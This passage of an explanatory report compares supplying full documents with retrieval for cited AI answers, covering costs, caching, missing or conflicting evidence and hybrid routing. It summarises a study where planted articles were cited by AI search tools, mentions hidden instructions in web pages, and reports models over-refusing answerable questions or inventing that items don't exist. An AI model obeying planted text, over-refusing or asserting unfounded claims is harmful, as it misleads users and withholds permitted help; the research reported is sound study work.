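Hamilton and colleagues left retrieval charges out of these costs because they were comparatively small. That is true of embedding and storage, but OpenAI also charges $2.50 per 1,000 calls to file search, its hosted retrieval tool, through its Responses API. Adding that quarter of a cent to the cost of each question would reduce the gap from about 26 times to 20 times for mini and 11 times for nano.

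#### Why reading 30 times as much took no longer

| Method | Average time | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | 4.69 seconds | 2.82 seconds |
| Keyword retrieval | 5.09 seconds | 3.63 seconds |
| Semantic retrieval | 5.40 seconds | 4.00 seconds |

The long-context answers were slightly faster on average, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Reading the prompt is often a small part of the wait. *Knowledge Compounding* (2026) reports that, for one retrieval-based answer from GPT-5.4, the search took 0.12 seconds, the first token took another 0.38 seconds, and writing the 356-token answer took 2.85 seconds. A faster search would hardly have shortened the wait.

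Caching may also have shortened the long-context times, and Hamilton and colleagues list it as a possible explanation. They sent the manuals in the same order every time, which lets OpenAI's servers automatically reuse earlier computation. A model reading a 248,000-token document for the first time could take longer.

### Prompt caching

A model computes numbers called keys and values for each token in a prompt, and uses them in attention when it processes later tokens. Prompt caching saves these numbers so that when another request begins with exactly the same text, the model can reuse them and process only what follows. The model can still use the whole document, and OpenAI and other providers charge much less for the reused part.

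The costs in the token tax study match full, uncached prices. GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 per million input tokens, so the 247,754 input tokens for a question cost $0.1858. The study's total is less than a tenth of a cent higher, and that difference would cover writing the answer. If cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, the same question costs about $0.019. That is about 3 times the $0.007 cost of semantic retrieval, down from about 26 times at full price.

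Some discounts are now larger. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists cached input at a tenth of the normal price for most Claude models, a twentieth for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and a fortieth for Fable 5.2. OpenAI charges a tenth or a twentieth of the normal price for cached input on its recent models. The next table applies November 2026 prices to the study's token counts and assumes a 150-token answer. The figures are rough because companies split text into tokens differently.

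| Model | All documents, full price | All documents, cached | Retrieved passages | Cached cost compared with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $2.49 | $0.256 | $0.092 | 2.8 times |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.50 | $0.026 | $0.018 | 1.4 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1.00 | $0.053 | $0.037 | 1.4 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $1.99 | $0.056 | $0.073 | 0.8 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.124 | $0.013 | $0.0009 | 14 times |

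Reading all three manuals from the cache costs less than reading a few fresh passages with Fable 5.2, but more with Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's *Pricing* sets Haiku's rate per token five times higher for prompts over 100,000 tokens, and cached tokens count towards that limit. Without caching, supplying the manuals to Haiku costs about 136 times as much as retrieval.

Caching saves much less money with retrieval, because the passages change with every question and only the instructions stay the same. In *Knowledge Compounding*, caching a fixed prompt of 709 tokens reduced the cost of a question by about 12%. Most of the cost came from generating the answer, which caching can't make cheaper.

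#### When a cache expires

The cached column in the table shows the cost if the documents are already in the cache for every question. Putting them there also costs money, and they don't stay for long.

| Provider | Lifetime | Cost of writing, compared with normal input |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 minutes | 1.25 times |
| Anthropic | 1 hour | 2 times |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | At least 30 minutes | 1.25 times |
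| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | At least 12 hours | 2.5 times |

Each use of Anthropic's 5-minute cache renews it at no extra cost. The five minutes start when a request begins, so if Claude takes four minutes to write an answer, the user has about one minute to ask the next question before the cache expires.

A cache that nobody reuses makes the question more expensive. If h is the share of questions that find the documents in the cache, the average price of the input, relative to the normal price, is

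0.1 × h + 1.25 × (1 − h)

This is below 1 only when h is above about 22%. Suppose the lawyer asks eight questions about a contract, an hour apart. If a 30-minute cache has expired each time, she pays for the equivalent of ten full readings, compared with eight without caching. With the 12-hour option, she pays for the equivalent of 2.5 readings for the first question and 0.1 for each of the other seven, or 3.2 in total.

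Google charges for storing a cache as well as for reading it. In August 2026, storage for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $4.50 per million tokens per hour, so keeping the three manuals cached all month would cost about $800, not including the charges for answering questions.

#### When a cache stops matching

The cache can only reuse text that exactly matches an earlier prompt from the start. If a developer puts the current time above the documents, nothing after the time can be reused, because the time changes with each request. Reordering the documents or editing a paragraph also prevents reuse from that point on, though the text before the change can still be reused. Fixed documents should therefore come first and the question last.

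Switching citations or web search on or off also invalidates the cache, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, because both change the instructions that come before the documents. A developer who caches a set of contracts and then turns on citations pays to write the contracts to the cache again.

Several questions sent at once can miss the cache too. Anthropic makes an entry available only after the first response begins, so a developer with 20 questions about one document can avoid this by sending the first and waiting for its answer to start before sending the rest. Very short documents can't be cached, because the minimum is 512 tokens on most of the newest Claude models and 1,024 on OpenAI's.

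### When does retrieval pay for itself?

A retrieval system has costs that don't depend on how many people use it, and it saves money on each question. The break-even point is

questions per month = fixed monthly cost / (cost with all documents − cost with retrieval)

At the study's prices for GPT-5.4 mini, each question costs $0.186 with all the manuals and $0.007 with retrieval, without caching. Retrieval therefore saves about $0.179 per question. If it has a fixed cost of $500 a month, the company recovers that after about 2,800 questions. With cached input at a tenth of the price, retrieval saves only $0.0122 per question, and the company needs about 41,000 questions.

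A company that gets 41,000 questions a month, almost one a minute, can expect the manuals to be in the cache most of the time. Halving the price of cached input again would raise the break-even point to roughly 170,000 questions a month. If cached input were priced at a fortieth of the normal rate, retrieval would never recover its fixed cost on a collection of this size.

Computing would account for little of the $500. At the price Hamilton and colleagues give for OpenAI's embedding model, $0.02 per million tokens, encoding the lawyer's archive of 50,000 contracts would cost about $12. If software split the archive into 500-token passages, the text and vectors would take up about nine gigabytes, and OpenAI would charge about $25 a month to store them. Most of the fixed cost is probably the time of the people who maintain the system.

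The formula also gives wrong answers the same value as right ones. In the study, giving mini all the manuals produced 8.6 more correct answers per 100 questions than semantic retrieval. Each extra correct answer cost about $2 at full price, or 14 cents with caching. A wrong answer about an emergency stop could easily cost a manufacturer more than that, so the cheaper system isn't necessarily the better purchase.

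For a single contract, the lawyer has no reason to build a search system. A typical contract has about 12,000 tokens, which cost less than five cents to read with Claude Opus 5.5 at full price. Retrieving only 8,400 of those tokens would save about a cent and a half.

Her archive is too large for any context window, but a model could still read it one contract at a time. Reading all 600 million tokens with Haiku 5.5 would cost about $60 per question, or half that through Anthropic's batch service, which doesn't return answers immediately. Either price is far too high for routine questions, but it might be worth paying for a question like "Which contracts have no notice period?", because a search that returns ten passages can't establish what the other contracts lack.

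### Storing facts from long conversations

Similarly, when a user returns to an old conversation, a chat assistant can send the whole history to the model again, or it can extract facts from the history once and retrieve only those that seem relevant. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compared the costs of these two approaches, assuming a 90% discount on cached input after the first question.

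The conversations averaged about 101,600 tokens. Using GPT-5 nano to extract the facts from one conversation cost about 4.4 cents. After that, each question to GPT-5 mini cost 0.13 cents. Sending the full history instead cost 2.65 cents for the first question and about 0.36 cents for each later one.

| Questions asked | Stored facts | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.0450 | $0.0265 |
| 5 | $0.0502 | $0.0408 |
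| 10 | $0.0568 | $0.0588 |
| 20 | $0.0700 | $0.0947 |

The stored facts became cheaper at the tenth question. With histories of 30,000 tokens the break-even point was 13 questions, and with 500,000 it was nine. The model leaves out the cost of hosting the database, which would delay the break-even point. A larger caching discount would also delay it, to about the twentieth question if cached input cost a twentieth of the normal price instead of a tenth.

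The saving is small compared with the loss of accuracy:

| Test | Stored facts | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | 49.0% | 82.4% |
| LoCoMo | 57.7% | 92.9% |
| PersonaMem v2 | 62.5% | 69.8% |

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit recommend stored facts for assistants that people use repeatedly, and describe the loss of accuracy as modest. That description is hard to accept for factual questions, given their own figures. On LongMemEval, the source of the conversations in the cost table, using stored facts for 20 questions would save 2.5 cents and produce almost seven fewer correct answers. The case for stored facts is stronger on PersonaMem v2, which tests whether an assistant stays consistent about a user's preferences and habits.

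Extraction is also a poor basis for citation because the system replaces the original text with short statements and loses details. In one example, a user mentioned doing yoga twice a week and later changed this to three times. The system still had "twice" in its stored facts, and the assistant gave that answer. Ordinary document retrieval would keep both original passages, although it might still find only the older one.

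### What a web search costs

Search fees are easy to compare, but they are often the smaller part of the bill.

| Provider | Fee per 1,000 searches | Charge for the text found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $10 | Normal input price |
| OpenAI | $10 | Normal input price |
| Google, Gemini 3 models | $14 after 5,000 free searches a month | Not part of the search fee |

The first two prices are from November 2026, and Google's is from August. Google charges for each query, and one user request may lead to several queries. Anthropic charges the same for a search however many results it returns, and doesn't bill failed searches.

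Claude can also open a web page for no extra fee, but the page's text is billed as input. Anthropic estimates 2,500 tokens for an average page, 25,000 for a long page of documentation and 125,000 for a research paper in PDF. With Opus 5.5, those cost 1 cent, 10 cents and 50 cents. The average page costs as much as the search that found it. Developers can limit how much text Claude takes from each page.

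### Methods that run the model many times

The approaches described so far need one answer and at most one search per question. Many methods that improve citations need much more work from the model.

| Method | Work for one answer |
|---|---|
| Search agent that searches ten times | 11 steps, each with all the earlier results in the prompt |
| Self-RAG | Up to ten candidates for each sentence it keeps |
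| WebGPT and GopherCite, choosing the best of 64 | 64 complete attempts |
| SelfCite, choosing the best of ten | Ten candidate citations per statement, with two scoring runs for each |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 extra runs, each on about half the document |
| AT2 | Less than half the time of one extra run, after about 64,000 runs of preparation |

#### Repeated searches

A search agent's prompt grows after every search, and each step uses the whole prompt again. Suppose an agent has 10,000 tokens of instructions and each search adds 5,000. After ten searches the prompt has only 60,000 tokens, but over the 11 steps the model has processed

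11 × 10,000 + 5,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 10) = 385,000 tokens

That is more than the three manuals in the token tax study. With Opus 5.5 the input would cost $1.54 at full price, and the ten search fees would add 10 cents. If each new piece of text went into the cache once and every later step reused it, the input would cost about 37 cents. WebGPT avoided most of this growth by starting each step with a fresh summary.

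*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured how caching affects real search agents. The agents had 10,000 tokens of instructions and answered research questions with repeated web searches. The researchers ran 40 sessions for each model and caching method. The best caching method for each of the four models cut costs by 41% to 80% and the wait for the first token by 6% to 31%.

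Caching only some of the text sometimes worked better than caching all of it. With GPT-4o, caching everything cut the cost by 48% but made the first token arrive 9% slower. Caching only the instructions saved almost as much and made the first token arrive 31% faster. Lumer and colleagues suspect that writing search results to the cache took time and brought little benefit. They recommend caching only text that stays the same.

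OpenAI, by contrast, currently recommends leaving the earlier conversation unchanged so that later steps can reuse all of it, which can save more than caching only the instructions. The length of the search results may explain much of the disagreement. In Lumer and colleagues' sessions, the instructions were long compared with everything else, so caching the rest could save little. It would save more for an agent that reads several long reports.

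#### Candidates and repeated attempts

If Self-RAG searches before every sentence, an eight-sentence answer can require 75 candidate sentences, five for the first sentence and ten for each of the other seven. The candidates are short, and a server can process them in parallel, so the user may not wait much longer, but the provider still has to pay for the computing.

Sampling 64 complete answers costs much more when each attempt does its own searches, as in WebGPT, than when all the attempts start from the same supplied document. A shared document can be processed once for all 64 answers, but writing them still costs 64 times as much as writing one.

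#### Removing text

Caching helps little with methods that remove text. Because ContextCite removes text at random, each new prompt usually stops matching the old one near the beginning of the document. For the three manuals, 32 such runs would process about four million tokens and cost about $3 at GPT-5.4 mini's full price, or 16 times the cost of the answer itself. Doing 256 runs would cost about $24.

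SelfCite has the same difficulty when it scores ten candidates, since half of the scoring runs use the document with only a few sentences removed. Training the model to choose better citations on the first attempt moves this cost to a single period before release. Both methods also need token probabilities, so a developer would probably run an open model and pay for hardware instead of tokens.

### Privacy and dependence on a provider

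A lawyer who pastes a contract into a commercial model sends the whole document to the provider. Retrieval sends the model only a few passages, but the index contains the entire archive. Retrieval therefore exposes less only if the firm runs the index and the embedding model itself. If the firm uses a hosted service, it sends that service all 50,000 contracts to build the index.

Web search can also leak information, because the queries go to a search service. A query that names a supplier and mentions early termination could reveal the company's plans even if the contract stays on its computers.

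Caching raises a smaller privacy concern. OpenAI warns that users of a shared application could learn what text someone else had sent by submitting guesses and seeing which ones hit the cache. Developers can prevent this by giving each customer a separate cache key. Anthropic never shares caches between organisations.

Some companies also need to control where the processing happens. Anthropic charges 10% more to keep it in the United States, and OpenAI charges 10% more for regional processing on models released since March 5, 2026. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that small manufacturers could run a small model and a retrieval system on their own premises. This would suit a factory with a poor internet connection or manuals that can't leave the site. They haven't tested whether the answers would be good enough.

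A developer who relies on an outside search service also accepts its index, ranking and prices. The same question may return different pages next month, and the developer may be unable to find out why. Prices can also change quickly. Google has announced that it will double the input price for Gemini 3.7 Flash on January 1, 2027. A firm that runs its own index can switch to another model and keep its search system, but one that uses a model provider's built-in search may have to replace both.

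## What happens when the evidence is missing, buried or unreliable?

Even a perfect citation can't show what is missing from the evidence. If an amendment to the lawyer's contract raised the notice period from 60 days to 90, a reader who checked only the original clause would not learn that the amendment exists.

### Missing evidence

If the lawyer supplied the contract but forgot the amendment, the model can't look for it. A search of the whole archive might find the amendment, but it might also miss a document that is there. Answers from supplied documents therefore depend more on the user knowing and remembering what to include, while answers from retrieval depend more on the search finding it. Benchmarks provide little evidence of how often people leave out a document that matters, because the researchers choose the documents. There is much more evidence about searches.

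A search for a single passage usually finds it. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) presents a benchmark built from the wiki of the video game *Minecraft*. For 91.0% of its 700 answerable questions, the five passages that the search returned included the one with the answer. Questions that need several passages are harder. If each of four passages had a 91% chance of being found, independently of the others, all four would be found only about 69% of the time (0.91⁴).

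Real searches do worse than that, because the agent often can't search for the later passages until it has found the earlier ones. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question asking who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. A search agent has to discover that Frederick Douglass published it before it can search for his wife, Helen Pitts Douglass. If it settles on William Cooper Nell, who only wrote for the paper, it uses its remaining searches to find out whom Nell married.

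In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 2,417 multi-hop questions from the MuSiQue dataset. At each step, they used a judging model to check whether the passages found so far were enough to answer that step.

| Step | Answerable from the passages found |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68.5% |
| 2 | 43.7% |
| 3 | 30.7% |
| 4 | 18.5% |

Mo and colleagues attribute the decline to passages that the search didn't return, but harder questions may explain some of it, since only the longer questions have a third or fourth step. They also found steps where the search returned the right passage, but the passage didn't state the fact needed. Ranking the same passages better can't supply that fact. It was missing from the right passage in 27.3% of steps by their main count and about 9% by a narrower one.

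In Wei and colleagues' tests on 1,000 MuSiQue questions, a search agent running GPT-4o-mini got 551 wrong. In 382 of those (69%), it had never retrieved a passage it needed. That share rose from 62% for two-step questions to 81% for four-step ones.

The agent could have found some of these passages. When the researchers gave it a checklist of unanswered sub-questions, without changing the search engine or the collection, the errors they attributed to a missing passage fell from 382 to 234. But total errors fell only from 551 to 533 (the accuracy they report elsewhere implies a larger fall, to 498). The agent gave up more often and marked sub-questions as answered before it had the evidence.

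The fall from 382 to 234 is also partly due to how errors were labelled. If the agent marked a sub-question as answered too early, the error counted as bad reasoning even when a passage was still missing. About 139 errors were classed as bad reasoning. If all of them lacked a passage, the true figure would be about 373, slightly below the original 382.

A model that already has every relevant document in its context window doesn't need this chain of searches, but it still has to connect the facts.

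### Do models decline to answer?

When the evidence is missing, a model should say so. Thakur and colleagues measured how often 27 models did this. They limited the search to wiki pages as they stood on 31 March 2025, then asked 300 questions about things that appeared on the wiki later. The models could also use their own knowledge.

One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the older pages don't mention it. Gemma 4 31B answered that the passages didn't contain the information. Llama 3.3 70B, working without a search, answered 8. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armour wasn't a recognised item, so it would provide 0. The researchers count only Gemma's reply as declining to answer, since there were no grounds for Qwen's claim that the item didn't exist. The lawyer would meet the same error if she asked about a side letter missing from the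 archive and the model answered that the companies had never signed one.

| Condition | Declined when the evidence was missing | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further rounds of search | 46.4% | 69.3% |

A single search made models far more likely to admit that they lacked the answer, but they still failed to admit it more than 40% of the time. Further searches made them less likely to admit it and barely improved accuracy. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then retrieved a passage about the Magma Cube and answered from that. Models also declined less often with ten passages than with five, so the cause may be the extra text rather than the extra searches, but the experiment couldn't separate the two.

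Larger models answered more accurately, but neither larger nor newer models were better at declining unanswerable questions. Training a model to abstain helps, but it can also make the model decline answerable questions. Trust-Align 3B, a small model fine-tuned to abstain, declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

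A model may also decline often because it is cautious in general. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. On average, the models declined only five percentage points more often after the change, and the increase was statistically clear for just two of them. Before the change, the Claude models declined 36% to 49% of the time, the Gemini models about 6%, and two of the three ChatGPT models almost never. The models differed much more in how readily they declined than in whether they detected that the correct option was missing.

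Even when models are given documents directly, they often fail to recognize that the evidence can't support an answer. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) started with questions that came with documents answering them, then altered either the question or the documents, for example by removing a fact or asking about a company division that doesn't exist. The model had to refuse and give the right reason. With one document, the best of more than 30 models, Claude 4 Sonnet, did so in 73.0% of cases. With several documents, the best was DeepSeek-R1 at 47.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet fell to 36.1%.

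Some of those failures were refusals for the wrong reason, which would still have protected the user. GPT-4o, for instance, answered only 4.3% of the spoiled single-document questions, but it did so by refusing broadly, including more than 60% of the answerable questions. That would make it of little use to a lawyer reviewing contracts.

### Buried evidence

A model can also fail to use the right passage even when it is in the context window. This mainly affects supplied documents, because retrieval normally gives the model only a few passages. A search agent that keeps all its earlier results can have the same problem.

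*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) made the problem widely known. The researchers gave models a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and changed that document's position in the set. Models did best when the document came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. With 20 or 30 documents, GPT-3.5 Turbo could do worse than it did with none.

Models soon got better at finding a single fact, and by 2025 GPT-4o scored above 70% on most tests of this kind, even with 128,000 tokens of text. *Ref-Long* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) therefore set a harder task that is closer to citation, in which the model has to identify which documents mention a given item.

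Researchers cut essays into documents of about 1,000 tokens and inserted five sentences into each, such as "The little penguin counted 7 ★". A model had to list every document that contained a particular number. In the hardest version there were 24 documents and only 20 possible numbers, so each number appeared in about six documents. GPT-4o gave exactly the right list in 85% of tasks with eight documents, 43% with 16 and 19% with 24. On a sample of 50 of the longest tasks, two PhD students scored 92%, taking about two minutes per task, while GPT-4o scored 14%.

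The 19% makes GPT-4o look worse than it was, because a list with even one missing document counts as wrong. A model that found each of six documents 76% of the time, and never added a wrong one, would also score about 19%, since 0.76⁶ ≈ 0.19. A user who wants one good citation may not notice a missing document, but a lawyer who asks for every clause that mentions the registered office will.

The students kept a running index of numbers and documents as they read. When GPT-4o was prompted to do the same, its score rose from 19% to 34%, but weaker models mostly did no better or got worse.

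*A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on facts hidden in a long series of invented biographies, which no model could have memorised. In one task, the model had to answer a question and cite the right biography by number. In another, it had to answer if the fact was in the text and decline if the researchers had removed it. Almost all of the 18 models did nearly perfectly with 2,000 tokens of text, then got worse as the text grew towards 128,000. None averaged above 90% on citing and declining. GPT-4o was the best at understanding and reasoning but ranked lower on these two tasks.

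Yang and colleagues report that a fact is easier to find when the text around it is about something else, and that performance drops as the number of competing details rises. On these findings, a notice period is harder to find in a folder of 20 near-identical supplier contracts than in one long contract surrounded by unrelated papers.

All these scores come from models that newer ones have overtaken. In the token-tax study, small models from 2026 did better with three complete manuals in the context window than with a few retrieved passages, so at that length burying the evidence did less harm than relying on retrieval. Some older weaknesses remain, though. In the 2026 biomedical tests, models mostly cited the first two of five documents. Overlooking a single fact is now a smaller worry than producing an incomplete list or confusing two similar documents.

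### Conflicting evidence

When a document contradicts what a model learned in training, the model sometimes answers from its training anyway, often without warning the user. A related problem arises when a question mentions something that is neither in the documents nor part of what the model learned. Reasoning before answering can make this worse. When Thakur and colleagues turned reasoning on without letting the models search, eight of 13 models became significantly less likely to answer that they didn't know. Most often, they answered instead that the thing didn't exist.

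Documents can also contradict each other. In Muhamed and colleagues' benchmark, one document might give a company's revenue as $10 million and another as $12 million, with no way to tell which is right. The correct response in the benchmark is to refuse to answer and name the contradiction. If the inconsistency is minor and the documents provide a way to resolve it, the correct response is to answer.

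When two contract documents give different notice periods, the conflict can usually be resolved because the later document normally replaces the earlier. A lawyer would want the model to give the current notice period, cite both clauses and mention the dates. A refusal would be less helpful, and an answer based on one clause with no mention of the other could be wrong.

Retrieved sources are more likely to conflict than supplied documents, because archives keep old versions and the web holds pages of every age. Retrieval can also hide a conflict. If the search returns only the old version of a contract, the model has no contradiction to report, whereas it may detect one if the user supplies both versions.

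### Machine-written and planted pages

Web retrieval is the most exposed to bad sources because anyone can publish on the web. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search tools. They collected 26,266 different sources and could extract the text of 19,154. Pangram, a detection program, classified 3,056 of these (16%) as AI-generated.

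| Search tool | AI-generated share of the sources checked |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The true share is probably higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts by people, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text. If those error rates hold everywhere, the true share is about 23%. This is only a rough correction, because articles from those sites may be unusually hard or easy to detect.

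An AI-generated page isn't necessarily wrong. Allaham and Diakopoulos measured who or what wrote the sources and did not check whether the sources were accurate. The risk is that a search tool cites a page that no person has checked and presents it the same way as a government report.

A planted page is a more direct threat. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary accounts could get made-up material into AI answers. They wrote articles on an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion about an existing subject, and posted all three on nine public sites that AI search tools often cite. The articles included statistics, quotations or links to make them look authoritative. Within seven days, eight of ten tools had cited articles on the invented concept. These included ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity and Grok, but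 not DeepSeek or Qwen.

The next table covers only the answers each tool gave from the day it first cited the planted articles on that topic. The last column counts answers that contained a distinctive phrase or number from the articles.

| Topic | Answers that cited the articles | Answers that repeated their details |
|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 36.5% | 4.7% |
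| Opinion on an existing subject | 18.8% | 3.5% |

Over the whole week, across all ten tools and three topics, 17.5% of answers cited the planted articles and 7.5% repeated their details. The invented concept did so well partly because nothing else on the web mentioned it, whereas planted articles on existing subjects had to compete with other pages. Liu and colleagues don't claim that planting articles can reliably change a chosen answer. An answer could also cite a planted page without repeating its distinctive details. Perplexity cited articles on the invented concept in 37% of its answers after the first citation, but none of them contained the planted details.

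Where an article appeared mattered more than how many copies there were. The team posted conflicting articles on five little-discussed topics, putting one version on a site that AI tools often cite and the other on a site that they rarely cite. The version on the often-cited site appeared in answers first. A search tool's tendency to cite certain sites can therefore determine which of two conflicting pages is used before the model has compared them.

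Companies already sell "generative engine optimisation", which means shaping web content so that AI systems will use it. According to *GEOHunter* (2026), agencies in China advertise distribution to a dozen content platforms as a way to get AI assistants to recommend a brand. Liu and colleagues paid one vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. The vendor published 13 posts, and an AI search tool cited one of its pages within an hour. This was a single purchase, so it shows that the method can work but not how often.

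Fictional pages can mislead professionals too. Elliott (2026), in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, describes AI search answers that drew on a real company's fictional website. The answers nearly convinced the reporter, from the investigative newsroom ProPublica, that a story had missed something major. The phone numbers listed online for the supposed oil storage multinational also belonged to a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office.

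The two main studies suggest that AI-generated sources and planted posts need different defences. In the audit, the 25 most-cited sites supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated sources, so a tool that cited only popular sites would avoid nearly all of them. Citing only popular sites would do little against planted posts, because many of those sites accept posts from anyone. Liu and colleagues tested 22 publishing sites and found that 15 had low or medium barriers to both registering and posting.

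A real page can still be a poor source for the question. *Verified Misguidance* judged that 27.1% of citations came from a type of source unsuited to the subject. Of all citations, 29.2% were to blogs and social media, 21.1% to company pages, 17.5% to official institutions and 8.8% to research. For most models, the rate of unsuitable sources was nearly twice as high on subjects such as medicine, law and finance as on other subjects, partly because the study applied stricter standards to them.

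Web pages and documents can also contain hidden instructions that a model may follow instead of the user's.

Supplied documents can also be wrong, outdated or one-sided. If the lawyer uploads only the letters from the supplier's solicitors, the model can cite them accurately and still reproduce the supplier's version of the dispute. She can at least allow for this bias, because she knows who wrote the letters.

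### More citations, more confidence

Readers might catch many of these problems by opening the sources, but citations seem to reassure people who don't. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected more than 24,000 conversations in which people compared answers from different AI search systems. People tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't directly support the claims. Ding and colleagues measured trust rather than preference in their experiment with random links, and trust was lower when participants checked the citations.

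The number of citations in an answer is a mixed sign of their quality. In *Verified Misguidance*, as answers included more citations, the share that failed to support their claims fell from 35% to 28%, but the share from unsuitable sources rose from 22% to 31%.

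## When should the two be combined, and how can the citations be checked?

Many systems combine the two approaches when an archive is too large to give the model in full for every question. In an archive of 50,000 contracts, for example, a search can find the few that are relevant, but the passages it returns may leave out an exception three pages later. The system can instead use the search to choose the contracts, then give the model those contracts in full.

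### Search for documents, then cite sentences

The simplest combination uses a search to choose the documents and then treats them as if the user had supplied them. For the lawyer's archive, it would work like this:

1. Software searches the archive by passage, as in ordinary RAG.
2. It looks up which contracts the best passages came from and loads those contracts in full, along with any amendments filed under the same contract number.
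3. The model answers and cites numbered sentences, as it would with any supplied document.

If the ten best passages come from four contracts of average length, supplying the full contracts increases the prompt from about 5,000 tokens to about 48,000, but the search only has to find the right contract, not the right clause. An ordinary database lookup retrieves the amendments even if their wording doesn't resemble the question, as long as they were filed correctly.

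In Anthropic's Claude app, a project (a workspace with its own uploaded files) starts with the full files in the model's context window. According to Anthropic's *What are projects?*, projects on paid plans switch automatically to retrieval when the files approach the window's limit, which raises capacity by up to ten times. Anthropic says that response quality holds up but gives no figures there. After the switch, users have less reason to trust a negative answer. "The contract has no such clause" may only mean that the search didn't return the clause, whereas before the switch the model had the whole contract in context.

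### Search results as citable blocks

A developer can also keep the retrieved passages short and still get precise citations. Anthropic's *Search results* describes the steps:

1. Claude calls the developer's search tool, or the developer runs the search first and puts the results in the request.
2. Each result has a source label, a title and one or more blocks of text. The developer turns citations on, since they are off by default.
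3. Claude cites one or more consecutive blocks, and the API returns their full text with the label, title and block numbers.

Claude can't cite part of a block, so smaller blocks give narrower citations. In one of Anthropic's examples, a single block covers both access keys and rate limits, and the citation for a statement about keys quotes the text on both.

The same example shows a limit of checking citations. The user asks how to authenticate requests and what the rate limits are. The printed answer omits the rate limits, although the quotation beside it includes them. Both citations are sound, so checking them alone would not reveal the omission.

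A single request can include both documents and search results, so the lawyer could supply one contract in full and let the model search the archive for related ones. If a search finds nothing, Anthropic recommends returning a plain message that there were no results, so that Claude can explain this to the user.

### Loading the full text only when needed

For many questions, reading the full text doesn't change the answer. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Michigan, compared answers based on five retrieved passages with answers based on the full text. The two answers were identical for 63% of questions, but some of these answers were wrong, so agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right.

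The researchers used this overlap to design Self-Route, which has two steps:

1. The model receives the question and the five best passages, of 300 words each. It either answers or replies that the passages don't contain the answer.
2. If it declines, software gives it the full text and asks again.

| Model | Retrieval only | Self-Route | Full text | Tokens used by Self-Route, compared with full text |
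|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.3 | 46.4 | 49.7 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 32.6 | 48.9 | 48.7 | 61% |

The scores are averages over nine sets of questions. The cost fell by 65% for Gemini and 39% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o saved less because it declined more often, but it lost no accuracy.

The questions that retrieval couldn't answer were mostly of four kinds. Some needed the answer to an earlier step, some were too general to make a good search query, some were long and complicated, and some depended on the whole text. For example, a reader has to work out what caused the shadow behind the spaceship in a story about a space voyage, because the passage that reveals the cause doesn't mention the shadow.

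Self-Route works only if the model admits that the passages are insufficient, which models often fail to do. Newer routers use other signals.

#### Measuring the model's uncertainty

Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window: An Adaptive Entropy-Based Routing Framework*, use entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Their system, EDAR, averages it over the first m tokens of the answer:

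H = −(1/m) Σₜ Σ_w pₜ(w) log pₜ(w)

Here pₜ(w) is the probability of token w at position t, and m is 30. If the model gives one token nearly all the probability at each position, H is close to 0. If it splits the probability equally among four tokens each time, H is log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. That is above the threshold of 1.2, so the system would discard the answer and start again from the full text. A small classifier sends questions about a whole document straight to the full text.

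On LongBench v2, a set of questions about very long documents, EDAR scored 56.9%, compared with 41.2% for retrieval alone and 58.4% for the full text. It cost about 2.4 cents per question instead of 8.2. The average wait was 9.8 seconds, against 48.5 for the full text and 1.2 for retrieval.

The team reports that only 18.2% of questions went to the full text, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of 15.7 points over retrieval. If that share held for LongBench v2, at least 86% of those questions must have changed from wrong to right, although the long-context model answered only 58% of all questions correctly. Perhaps the 18.2% excludes questions that the classifier sent there directly, or perhaps EDAR's reranker improved its retrieval over the simple baseline. In either case, the entropy signal may account for less of the gain than the headline result suggests.

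A confident model can also be wrong. If it answers from an outdated clause without hesitation, EDAR will accept the answer.

#### Deciding before the search

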